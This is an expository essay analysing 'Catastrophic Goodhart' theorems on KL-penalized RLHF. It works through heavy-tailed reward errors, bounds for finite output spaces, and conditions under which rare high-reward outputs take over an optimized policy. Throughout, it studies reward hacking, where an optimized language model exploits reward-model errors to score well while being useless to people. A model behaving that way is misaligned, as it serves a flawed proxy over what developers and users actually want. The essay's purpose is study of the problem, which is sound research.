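# What heavy-tail results mean for language models with finite output spaces

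## What do the heavy-tail results say, and why is a language model's output space finite?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers start with a model that already produces fluent text. They collect human judgments of its answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The reward model always scores some answers wrongly, so a language model trained hard against it can end up producing text that scores well but is useless to people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

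The usual safeguard is a penalty on how far the trained model drifts from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. Their theorem concerns rewards with no upper limit. A language model with a limit on the length of its answers can produce only finitely many different answers, so its reward has a maximum and the theorem does not directly apply to it.

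### The penalized objective

The base policy, written π0, is the language model before this optimization. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The proxy reward U is the score that training maximizes, the true utility V is what the developers want, and the error X is the difference between them, so that U = V + X. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far a new policy π has moved from the base policy:

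KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

The sum runs over all outputs y, and because the logarithm is natural the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when π often produces outputs that π0 almost never does. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward under π and β, the KL penalty coefficient, is the price of one nat in units of reward. When this objective has a maximum, the best policy is an exponential tilting of the base policy, a standard result that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, restate for language models: multiply each output's base probability by exp(U/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β means a steeper tilt.

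A model with three possible outputs, taken from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), is enough to see the machinery work.

| Output | Base probability | True utility V | Proxy reward U | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

The proxy orders the two common outputs correctly, since A scores higher than B on both proxy reward and true utility. The rare output C has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true utility. Under the base policy, the average true utility is 0.74. With β = 0.03, the tilted policy mostly answers A, and the average rises to 0.86. With β = 0.005, it answers C about 69% of the time, and the average drops to 0.55. A policy that always answers C has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. This equals the surprisal of C, which is the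 negative logarithm of its base probability.

A modest penalty per nat keeps C rare here because C's advantage over A is only 0.02. Suppose instead that the reward model gave C a score of 100. Raising its probability from 2% to 12% would then add about 10 to the average reward and increase the KL divergence by only 0.12 nats, so no ordinary β would prevent it. The theorems describe what happens when there is always another output like this one, rarer and with a still larger reward.

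### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues use a standard definition. A random quantity X (the error, say, or the whole proxy reward) is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

The probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx), however small t is. Taking logarithms turns this into an equivalent condition that is easier to use:

x / ( −ln P(X > x) ) → ∞ as x → ∞.

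The denominator is the surprisal of the event X > x. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the size of rare values therefore grows faster than their surprisal, and the ratio of the two is unbounded. In a light-tailed distribution, the upper tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, so the ratio stays bounded for large x.

| Tail probability P(X > x) | Ratio at x = 100 | Ratio at x = 10,000 | Type |
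|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.02 | 0.0002 | light |
| e^(−x) | 1 | 1 | light |
| e^(−√x) | 10 | 100 | heavy |
| x^(−3), for x ≥ 1 | 7.2 | 362 | heavy |

The first three rows resemble members of one family, with tails that fall roughly like exp(−x^θ) for θ = 2, 1 and ½. Zhang and colleagues build their analysis on this family, whose heavy-tailed members are those with θ below 1. At x = 100, the e^(−√x) tail has a higher ratio than the power law x^(−3), although the power law's ratio is far higher at larger x. The definition constrains only the ratio's limit as x grows, not its value at any particular x. When a reward has a maximum, we can only compare ratios at particular values of x below that maximum.

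### The four theorems

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues is about distributions of numbers. If Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any target M, however high, and any KL budget ε, however small, some distribution P has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

The proof constructs P directly. Shift Q so that its mean is zero, fix a constant c, and pick a threshold t. Scale up the part of Q above t until its total probability is c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. The upper part now contributes at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean. Its contribution to the KL divergence is at most about

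(c/t) · ( −ln Q(X > t) ),

which is c divided by the ratio from the previous section, evaluated at t. Now let t grow. The ratio goes to infinity, so the cost goes to zero, while the mean stays at c or above. Since c was arbitrary, the theorem follows.

The power law x^(−3) shows how quickly the KL divergence shrinks as the threshold t rises. With c = 10, the construction raises the mean by about 15, and the KL divergence is 1.06 nats at a threshold of 100, 0.02 at 10,000, and 0.0003 at a million. The gain is 15 rather than 10 because values above the threshold average 1.5 times the threshold. If the boosted probability shrinks a little more slowly than 1/t, for instance like t^(−0.8), the mean goes to infinity while the divergence still vanishes. With the light tail e^(−x), a gain of about c requires a divergence of about c nats, whatever the threshold.

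Theorem 3 extends the result about numbers to language models, which choose tokens one after another. Appending a token to a text has only one possible outcome, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so one can multiply the probability of each output by a factor that depends only on its reward. Outputs with equal reward keep their relative odds, so the KL divergence between the new policy and the base policy, taken over whole outputs, equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. Some policy produces the new distribution because any distribution over finished texts determines a probability for each next token. Therefore, if the reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with average reward as high as one likes and KL divergence from the base policy as low as one likes.

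Such a policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time. Very occasionally it produces an output with a gigantic score.

By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that if Q is light-tailed, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the mean of P, and the mean of P approaches the mean of Q as the divergence goes to zero. If Q is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a divergence of d nats can raise the mean by at most √(2d), which is 1.41 for one nat and 0.14 for a hundredth of a nat.

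The warning about RLHF follows from both facts together when the true utility V is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed enough to make the proxy reward U heavy-tailed too. Theorem 3 shows that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Theorem 2 shows that their average true utility approaches the base policy's as that divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though "catastrophic" slightly overstates it. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier forum post from the same project, objected that being no better off than before optimization is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing one skill while learning another.

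These are existence results. Under a heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective has no maximum, because the average of exp(U/β) is infinite and the tilted policy cannot be normalized. Training therefore has no single optimum to approach. Kwa and colleagues note that the low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which could leave room for true utility to grow as well.

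Theorem 4 is the optimistic result. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the average true utility of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The formal statement omits independence, but the heading above it and the discussion of limitations both include it. The last line of the published proof assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but the result follows quickly from independence. Since exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), tilting on the proxy shifts the distribution of V exactly as far as tilting on V itself would. The error also rises, but this doesn't reduce V.

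Independence is a strong assumption, though the first three theorems do not need it. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that proxies usually fail because they behave differently outside the circumstances that made them attractive. For example, smiles on human-looking faces are a fair sign of happy humans until someone fills the world with smiling replicas. Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) is an attempt to formalize Goodhart's law without it.

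Other proofs also show the importance of tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between a goal and its measure as optimization of the measure intensifies. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form holds. Kwa and colleagues also prove two theorems about keeping only outputs above a reward threshold, with the same division between heavy and light tails.

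### Counting the outputs

These results require arbitrarily large rewards, but a language model has a finite number of possible outputs. It builds text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabularies listed in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) range from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues sampled outputs of up to 133 tokens from a Llama chat model. With 32,000 choices for each token, there are 32,000^133, or about 10^599, sequences of 133 tokens. Including shorter sequences adds about 0.003%.

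They cite more than 10^2000 possible sequences, which is consistent with another of their experiments, where sequences of 1,024 random tokens allow about 10^4613 possibilities. Current limits on output length are far higher. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's documentation page for a model released in September 2026, lists a maximum output of 128K tokens. The page doesn't list the model's vocabulary size, but a vocabulary as large as gpt-oss's would allow about 10^679,000 outputs of that length.

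Both 10^599 and 10^679,000 are finite, though far too large for anyone to list that many sequences. A finite list of scores has a largest entry, u. The probability that U exceeds u is exactly zero, so for every x above u, the product e^(tx) · P(U > x) is also zero for any t. The reward is therefore not heavy-tailed, and neither are V and X, provided each output has a definite value of each.

This argument depends on the length limit. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings, a countably infinite set, and proves that transformer models stop with probability 1. So without a limit every output is still finite, but there is no longest one, and the reward can grow without bound as outputs get longer. If the chance of an output longer than n tokens falls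 like e^(−n) and the reward model gives n tokens a reward of n², the reward has the heavy tail e^(−√x), which a length limit would rule out.

Taken literally, Theorems 1 and 3 never apply to a model with a length limit, because no reward over its outputs satisfies their premise. This is especially awkward for Theorem 3, because Kwa and colleagues set it up by describing a text as finished when it reaches an end marker or exceeds a certain length, which already makes the set of texts finite. Theorem 4 doesn't apply either, since it needs an unbounded V and a continuous U, but Theorem 2, the reassuring result, always does.

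Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their experiments that a distribution over a finite set is bounded and cannot technically be heavy-tailed, and that a model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible inputs. For their purposes, a reward or error is "effectively heavy-tailed" if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution models it well on its support (the values it can take). Their measurements suggested that the reward models they tried have light tails in this looser sense.

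It is a sensible way to talk, but no theorem in the paper supports it. The paper doesn't specify how large "sufficiently large" is, give a standard for a good fit, or link either to β. It also recommends a bounded reward function as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but every language model with a length limit already has a bounded reward function. The recommendation is therefore meaningful only if the size of the bound matters, not just its existence.

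The power-law example supports the same conclusion. If that distribution is cut off at 20,000, it has a maximum and is therefore light-tailed by definition, but a threshold of 10,000 still raises the mean by about 13 for 0.02 nats, nearly the same trade-off as before. If it is cut off at 5, no policy can raise the mean by 13, however many nats it uses. Both rewards are bounded and follow the same heavy-tailed curve up to their maximum, yet only the first behaves as the theorem describes for unbounded rewards. Whether the looser reading is justified therefore depends on how large the maximum is and how far out the heavy-tailed shape holds.

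## What changes when the reward has a maximum?

When the reward has a maximum, the penalized objective has an optimal policy for every β above zero, and a small KL budget allows only a limited gain in average reward. Neither holds when the reward has an unbounded heavy tail. If the maximum is large, however, the limit on the gain can be too loose to matter, and a rare output with an extreme score can still dominate the optimal policy. Whether it does depends mainly on the output's reward and surprisal, and on β.

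### An optimal policy always exists

The tilted policy exists whenever its normalizing constant, Z = E[exp(U/β)] under the base policy, is finite. If no output scores above u, then Z is at most exp(u/β), so the tilted policy π* is well defined for every β > 0. It is also the only optimum. By construction, ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) = U(y)/β − ln Z. Substituting this into the KL divergence between any policy π and π* gives

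E[U] − β · KL(π‖π0) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π. It is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so the maximum of the objective is β · ln Z.

A maximum reward guarantees only that an optimal policy exists. For example, if the maximum is a million, the output that earns it has base probability 10^(−12), and β = 1, then Z is about e^999,972 and the optimal policy gives that output practically all the probability.

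### How much reward a KL budget can buy

The same identity limits the gain. Write r for the reward and m for its mean under the base policy, and replace β by 1/λ. Since the last term is never positive, every policy within a KL budget of ε nats satisfies

gain in mean reward ≤ ( ε + ln E exp(λ(r − m)) ) / λ, for every λ > 0.

Minimizing the right side over λ gives the largest gain any policy can achieve. The tilted policy whose divergence is exactly ε attains it. Once ε reaches the surprisal of the top-scoring outputs, the largest gain is the maximum reward minus m. The inequality is a standard tool in probability, and *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) states an equivalent form as its "transportation lemma". For language models, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that varying β traces out the best possible trade-off between reward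 and KL divergence.

To get a bound that needs only the reward's range R (its maximum minus its minimum), consider how ln E exp(λ(r − m)) grows with λ. It starts at zero with slope zero, and its second derivative is the variance of the reward under the policy tilted by λ. No quantity confined to an interval of length R has a variance above R²/4, the value for a fair coin flip between the two ends. Integrating twice shows that the logarithm is at most λ²R²/8. The gain is therefore at most ε/λ + λR²/8, and the best choice, λ = √(8ε)/R, gives

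gain ≤ R · √(ε/2).

For a reward range of R = 50 and a KL limit of ε = 0.01 nats, no policy can raise the mean reward by more than 3.5. The conclusion of Theorems 1 and 3, that some policy reaches any mean reward at any KL divergence, however small, therefore doesn't hold here. With a fixed range, the largest possible gain goes to zero as ε does. *What's in a ball?* (2015), a paper on worst-case estimates when a probability model may be wrong, had already pointed out that if the model is heavy-tailed, even the smallest KL ball around it contains alternatives with infinite mean. When the reward has a maximum, no distribution in the ball can have a mean reward above it.

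For R = 10^6, the same budget gives a bound of about 70,000, which excludes very little. The range alone is not enough to improve the formula. A reward that takes its highest and lowest values with equal probability nearly reaches the bound when ε is small, since moving the split from 50:50 to 57:43 uses 0.01 nats and raises the average reward by 7% of the range. Such a reward has no rare extremes, so a bound that must also hold for it cannot describe heavy tails well.

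Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound by another route but considers it unrealistic, because most reward models end in a linear layer whose output has no built-in limit. A fixed network scoring a finite list of texts does have a maximum reward, but he is right that it can't be read from the architecture, and a bound with an unknown R is hard to use. He works instead with sub-Gaussian rewards, for which ln E exp(λ(r − m)) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for some σ and every λ, and proves that the gain is at most σ√(2ε). Every bounded reward is sub-Gaussian with σ no larger than R/2, so a language model with a length limit always meets his condition. However, σ is also hard to determine, because it can be far larger than the standard deviation estimated from a sample.

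### The limit as β goes to zero

As β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the top-scoring outputs, in the proportions the base policy gave them. To see this, we can divide every output's weight by exp(u/β), where u is again the maximum. The top-scoring outputs then have their base probabilities as weights, while every other output's weight contains the factor exp(−(u − U(y))/β), which goes to zero. The policy's KL divergence tends to the surprisal of the set of top-scoring outputs, which is finite.

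Zhang and colleagues find the same threshold for Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence but penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Once the budget reaches the surprisal of the top-scoring set, the policy can put all its probability on that set. They call this case degenerate and say it rarely occurs in continuous problems. In a finite output space, it is the normal case if the base policy gives the top outputs some probability, though the required budget may be enormous.

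True utility tends to the utility of the top-scoring outputs. In the three-output example, this is output C's 0.4, well below the base policy's 0.74. The limit differs from both predictions for unbounded rewards, in which true utility returns to its base value (heavy-tailed error) or grows to infinity (independent light-tailed error and utility). It can be worse than the return to base value, which Kwa and colleagues called catastrophic. But if V and X are independent under the base policy, some outputs combine the largest V with the largest X. These outputs have the top score, so true utility rises to its maximum, however the error is distributed below its own maximum.

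*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this limit as a baseline for training with a verifier, a program that gives reward 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. The tilted policy moves probability toward accepted answers without changing their relative proportions. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, they therefore make up the same share of accepted answers as under the base policy, at every β.

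They then trained a very small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with only 100 possible answers to each, so that they could compute every probability exactly. The wrong share started at 12.8%. When the verifier never accepted the same wrong answer on more than one problem, training cut the share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rejecting an answer on one problem also lowers its probability on others. The β → 0 limit describes only the objective's optimum, which gradient training may not reach.

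Developers can also approach the limit without choosing a small β. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that tilts accumulate when each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Tilting K times at β is the same as tilting once at β/K. In the three-output example, six rounds at β = 0.03 are equivalent to one at β = 0.005, which turns a policy that mostly answers A into one that mostly answers C.

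For realistic output spaces, the tilted policy's behavior at small positive β matters more than its exact limit as β goes to zero. The highest-reward output is more probable than a less surprising runner-up only when β is below the gap in their rewards divided by the gap in their surprisals. Among 10^599 outputs, many will have nearly the highest reward, so at any usable β the policy favors outputs that combine a high reward with a surprisal that isn't too large.

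### A power law with a ceiling

An example shows how much of the heavy-tailed behavior remains when the reward has a maximum. Suppose the reward follows the power law P(X > x) = x^(−2) for x between 1 and a maximum B, and all the probability that the uncapped law would put above B is placed at B. The base probability of B is then B^(−2). We can raise the mean by about 10 by increasing the probability of B to 10/B and scaling all the other probabilities down.

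For B = 1,000, the base probability of the top value is 10^(−6), and the new probability is 0.01. The remaining outputs average 1.998, so the mean rises by

(0.01 − 0.000001) · (1,000 − 1.998) = 9.98.

The KL divergence has one term for the top value and one for everything else:

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The last column shows the top value's reward per nat, which is its reward above the base mean divided by its surprisal.

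| Maximum B | Base probability of B | New probability | Gain in mean | KL cost (nats) | Reward per nat of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/900 | 1/3 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 10^3 | 10^(−6) | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.08 | 72 |
| 10^6 | 10^(−12) | 10^(−5) | 10.0 | 0.00015 | 36,000 |
| 10^9 | 10^(−18) | 10^(−8) | 10.0 | 0.0000002 | 24 million |

The same gain requires far more KL divergence when the error has light tails. A normal error with standard deviation 1 needs 10²/2 = 50 nats, and an exponential error with mean 1 needs 10 − ln 11 = 7.6 nats. These two figures are minimums, whereas the table's figures are upper limits, because a policy that also raised the probability of values just below B would need slightly less.

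For large B, the KL divergence needed for a gain of 10 is close to (10/B) · (ln(10B) − 1), so it falls almost in proportion to 1/B. It never reaches zero, because the range bound requires at least 2 · (10/R)² nats for that gain. With a maximum of a million, this lower bound is 0.0000000002 nats. The conclusion of Theorem 1 is therefore strictly false for every row of the table, though for someone training a model, the last two rows are practically the same as the unbounded case.

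The example also shows how loose the general bounds are. Take B = 10^6 and a budget of 0.01 nats. The range bound allows a gain of about 70,000. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds* contains a sharper inequality that uses the variance as well,

gain ≤ √(2 · variance · ε) + (2/3) · R · ε,

and since the variance here is only about 25, this comes to about 6,700. Minimizing the exact expression over λ gives roughly 530. A gain of 530 for a hundredth of a nat is still enormous, but it is less than 1% of what the range bound permits.

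Mroueh's parameter σ has a related problem. For B = 1,000, the reward's standard deviation is 3.3, but σ has to be about 190 to account for the rare top value. Using the standard deviation as σ would be too optimistic by a factor of nearly 60.

### When does a rare set of outputs take over?

The table shows how cheaply a policy could exploit the top value. To find out whether the optimal policy does so at a given β, take a set S of outputs with base probability p and surprisal s = −ln p, and suppose for simplicity that every output in it has reward r. Tilting gives S a total weight of p · exp(r/β). Let W be the total weight of all other outputs, the sum of π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) over them. S receives more than half the probability when its weight exceeds W. Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and subtracting the base mean m gives the takeover condition:

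r − m > β · s + ( β · ln W − m ).

The left side is the extra reward of S. The first term on the right is the KL penalty for always answering from S. The expression in brackets is the gain from tilting on all the other outputs, because β · ln W is the highest value of the penalized objective that a policy can reach without using S. If rewards within S differ, replacing r with their base-weighted average still gives a sufficient condition.

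*GARDO* (2025), another paper on image generators, gives the odds between two outputs under the tilted policy as their base odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). In the three-output example, C scores 0.02 more than A, and its surprisal is ln(0.49/0.02) = 3.2 nats higher. C therefore becomes more likely than A when β drops below 0.02/3.2, or about 0.006.

The bracketed term has a large effect in that case. C's reward is 0.088 above the base mean and its surprisal is 3.9 nats, so its reward per nat is 0.023. If the other outputs offered no gain over the base mean, C would take over at any β below 0.023. But A is common and scores almost as well, so tilting toward A yields most of the available reward for far fewer nats. As a result, C doesn't take over until β falls to just over a quarter of that value.

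When the other outputs offer little extra reward, the bracket is close to zero, and a rare set takes over roughly when its reward per nat exceeds β. A reward X is heavy-tailed if x / (−ln P(X > x)) grows without bound. That ratio is the reward per nat of the outputs scoring above x, with x used as their extra reward. So for every β, an unbounded heavy-tailed reward contains a set whose extra reward would outweigh its KL penalty. A finite output space has only finitely many sets of outputs, so one of the rare sets has the highest reward per nat. The finite counterpart of a heavy tail is a reward per nat that rises to a high peak. If β is well above the peak, no rare set takes over. For a normal reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ratio peaks at about 0.55, near x = 1.5, and then declines. For the capped power law, it keeps rising over the rare values up to B.

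With B = 1,000, the predicted takeover is near β = 72. Under the exact tilted policy, the top value has 2% of the probability at β = 100, half at β = 71 and 83% at β = 60. Even the 2% adds about 20 to the mean reward. Raising a set's probability from p to a small q takes about ln(q/p) − 1 nats of KL divergence per unit of added probability, which is less than the set's surprisal, the amount needed for a full takeover. Average reward can therefore rise well before typical outputs change, much as in the low-KL policies that Kwa and colleagues construct.

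They also report a search over token sequences that found one with a reward of 2.24 from a real reward model, against a base average of 0.33. Its surprisal was about 1,340 nats. Its reward gain over that average is about 0.0014 per nat, so it could dominate the model's output only at a β below that. However, the test also applies to sets of texts. If many texts share a trick, such as a closing phrase that the reward model overrates, the surprisal of the whole set can be far smaller than that of any one of them.

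### What "well-modeled by a heavy-tailed distribution" leaves out

Kwa and colleagues' looser definition depends on "sufficiently large" values and a good fit. The takeover condition instead compares the reward and surprisal of particular sets with β.

A good heavy-tailed fit is neither sufficient nor necessary for a high-reward output to take over. With B = 5, the power law's top value has a reward per nat of only 1.0, so any β comfortably above 1 keeps it from taking over. Now suppose the reward is normal with standard deviation 1, except for one glitch with a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 1,000. A normal curve would fit any ordinary sample well. But the glitch has a surprisal of 20.7 nats and a reward per nat of 48, so it takes over completely at β = 10.

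The reward's units also matter, because multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every reward per nat by 100 without changing the shape of the distribution. If β stays fixed, this can make a harmless reward exploitable. "Sufficiently large" therefore has to mean large compared with β times the surprisal.

This also makes the advice to use a bounded reward more specific. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, note that when rewards lie in a range of width R, the optimal policy multiplies no output's probability by more than about exp(R/β). Suppose developers clip the reward to the interval from −1 to 1, as researchers training agents on Atari games do with changes in score. At β = 0.1 the factor is at most e^20, or about 485 million, so a set of outputs with base probability below one in a billion stays below one half. At β = 0.01 the same clip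 allows a factor of e^200, which offers no practical protection. A clip helps against a given exploit when R/β is smaller than the exploit's surprisal (the negative natural log of its base probability).

Clipping rewards also has a drawback, which Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading agent. The agent's true objective may be heavy-tailed because financial returns are. If its rewards were clipped, it would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

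### Random rewards for the same output

So far each output has had one fixed reward. In practice, the same answer might please one rater and annoy another, or its value might depend on events after the model finishes. The distribution of observed rewards could then be unbounded and heavy-tailed even though the number of outputs is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that preceded the published proofs, left such random environments for later work.

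The argument still holds when a model produces a text and then receives a random reward, as long as each output's mean reward is finite. A policy sets the probability of each output but doesn't affect the randomness in the reward that follows. Its average reward is therefore the weighted average of the outputs' mean rewards, and a finite list of finite means has a maximum. The proof of the published Theorem 3 already reweights each text by its mean return. If every answer's reward is noise with mean zero and a power-law tail, the observed rewards are heavy-tailed, but no policy can raise the average.

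The argument would fail if an output's reward had an infinite mean, as when an answer triggers a payoff that exceeds x with probability 1/x. Giving that output any positive probability makes the average reward infinite while the KL divergence stays finite. Random rewards can also cause errors in training, which estimates means from a limited number of draws, but these errors don't change the optimum.

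### Failure without any tail

The takeover condition does not require a particular tail class, and a policy can fail badly even when every reward lies between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers, shown here for n = 1,000 human comparisons used to learn the reward.

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
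| a1 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| a3 | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

The learned reward swaps the values of the two rare answers, a1 and a2. In each comparison, a human compares two answers drawn from the base policy, and there is about a 13.5% chance that none of the 1,000 comparisons includes a1 or a2. In that case the true reward and the swapped one fit the data equally well, so the developers may learn the swapped one.

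Answer a2 scores 0.5 more than a0 and its surprisal is ln n higher, so by the pairwise form of the takeover condition it overtakes a0 when β < 1/(2 ln n), which is 0.072 for n = 1,000. At β = 0.15, the tilted policy answers a0 94% of the time, and true utility rises from the base policy's 0.25 to 0.47. At β = 0.05, it answers a2 96% of the time, and true utility falls to 0.02. More data helps only slowly, because the threshold is still 0.036 with a million comparisons and correspondingly rarer answers a1 and a2.

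Huang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too weak, and they propose adding a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. With this addition, the optimal policy multiplies an output's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, rather than exp(R/β). In the example, this caps the probability of a2 at roughly 1/(βn), and a suitable β reduces the loss relative to always answering a0 to the order of 1/√n. They also give a more elaborate construction in which no choice of β works well for KL regularization alone.

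The reward model in this example is excellent by the usual measure, with an average absolute error of 0.001 under the base policy. But that average weights each output by its base probability, so an average error of δ is compatible with an error of up to δ · e^s on an output with surprisal s. The KL penalty for always producing that output is β · s. At 20 nats and β = 0.1, the penalty is 2 units of reward, while an average error of 0.001 is compatible with an individual error of up to about 485,000. A maximum on the reward limits how large that error can be, but the optimal policy still fails once the error is large enough to satisfy the takeover condition, which takes an error of only 1 in the four-answer example.

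## Do longer outputs bring the infinite case closer?

A theorem about an infinite limit applies to a family of finite cases that approaches the limit, not to any single case. For language models, the natural family keeps the same kind of base policy and reward while the length limit T grows. Longer outputs bring the infinite case closer if the peak reward per nat, the highest ratio of extra reward to surprisal among rare sets of outputs, grows without bound as T increases. Then for any fixed β, some length limit is long enough for a rare set's extra reward to outweigh its KL penalty. If the peak stays bounded, a β well above the bound prevents rare sets from taking over the optimized policy at any length.

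The number of possible sequences always grows exponentially with T, but whether the peak grows depends on how the reward varies with length.

### Rewards that add up

Suppose every output has T tokens, and each token earns 0 points or 1 with equal probability under the base policy. The outputs that earn every point score T/2 above the mean and have a joint surprisal of T · ln 2, so their reward per nat is 0.72, whether T is 10 or 10,000. The outputs that earn at least 75% of the points score at least T/4 above the mean and have a joint surprisal of about 0.13T, which gives a ratio of about 1.9 at any large T.

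*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves a general version. It assumes that each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and that the reward is a sum of local terms that depend on neighboring contexts. The probability that the average reward per token reaches some level s above its mean then falls with output length T roughly like exp(−J(s) · T), where J does not depend on T. Extra reward and surprisal both grow in proportion to length, so their ratio depends only on s.

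The ratio grows with T for outputs close to the mean. The total score in the example has a standard deviation of √T/2. The ratio's peak, which is 0.55 for a standard normal reward, scales with that standard deviation and reaches about 9 at T = 1,024. But the base policy already produces outputs at that peak about once in 15 draws. The peak grows because the scores spread out, and dividing them by √T would remove the growth.

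This spreading can look like Theorem 1 because a fixed gain takes fewer nats as T grows. A gain of 10 points takes about 200/T nats, which is 0.2 nats at T = 1,000 and 0.002 at T = 100,000. But at the longer length, 10 points is just 0.06 standard deviations, while a heavy tail lets a policy gain several standard deviations using close to zero nats.

The additive case also depends on surprisal growing in proportion to length, which may not hold until outputs are very long. Suppose a model rarely enters a loop, with a surprisal of 10 nats, then repeats itself with probability 0.999 each time and otherwise stops. If each repetition adds one point to the reward, an output that reaches the length limit has a reward per nat of about T / (10 + 0.001T), where T is the number of repetitions.

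| Repetitions allowed | Surprisal (nats) | Reward per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 110 | 909 |

The ratio levels off at 1,000, but only at lengths where continuing the loop that far is less probable than entering it. A transformer always has some such ceiling. Du and colleagues prove that the probability of its end marker never falls below some ε > 0, however long the text already is. The chance of producing more than n tokens is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n, so its surprisal is at least εn. If no token adds more than b to the reward, the tail ratio x / (−ln P(U > x)) is at most b/ε at every length limit. The proof shows only that ε is positive, and if ε is one in a billion, the ceiling is too high to matter for any model now in use.

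### Rewards that multiply

Now suppose that the base policy continues a pattern with probability 1/4 each time, and that each repetition doubles the reward, starting from 1. The probability of at least k repetitions is 4^(−k), and the reward for k repetitions is 2^k. For rewards x that are powers of two,

P(reward ≥ x) = x^(−2), up to the maximum 2^T,

where T is again the number of repetitions that fit. Twenty repetitions are enough for the power law to span six powers of ten, from 1 to 1,048,576. If each repetition takes 50 tokens, that requires an output of only 1,000 tokens.

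This is a well-known way to produce power laws. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* calls it a combination of exponentials and gives an example from Reed and Hughes, in which populations grow exponentially and die out at a constant rate. Their sizes at extinction follow a power law, because large sizes require long survival, which is exponentially rare. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that the argument derives a surprising distribution from exponential relationships, which arise naturally in many processes.

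In general, a continuation probability p and a growth factor g give a tail of x^(−a), where a = ln(1/p) / ln g. When p = 1/4 and g = 2, the exponent a is 2 and the base mean stays near 1.5 at every T. When p = 1/2 and g = 2, a is 1 and the base mean is 1 + T/2. In this second case, the mean is finite at every finite T, as Theorem 1 assumes, but infinite in the limit as T grows.

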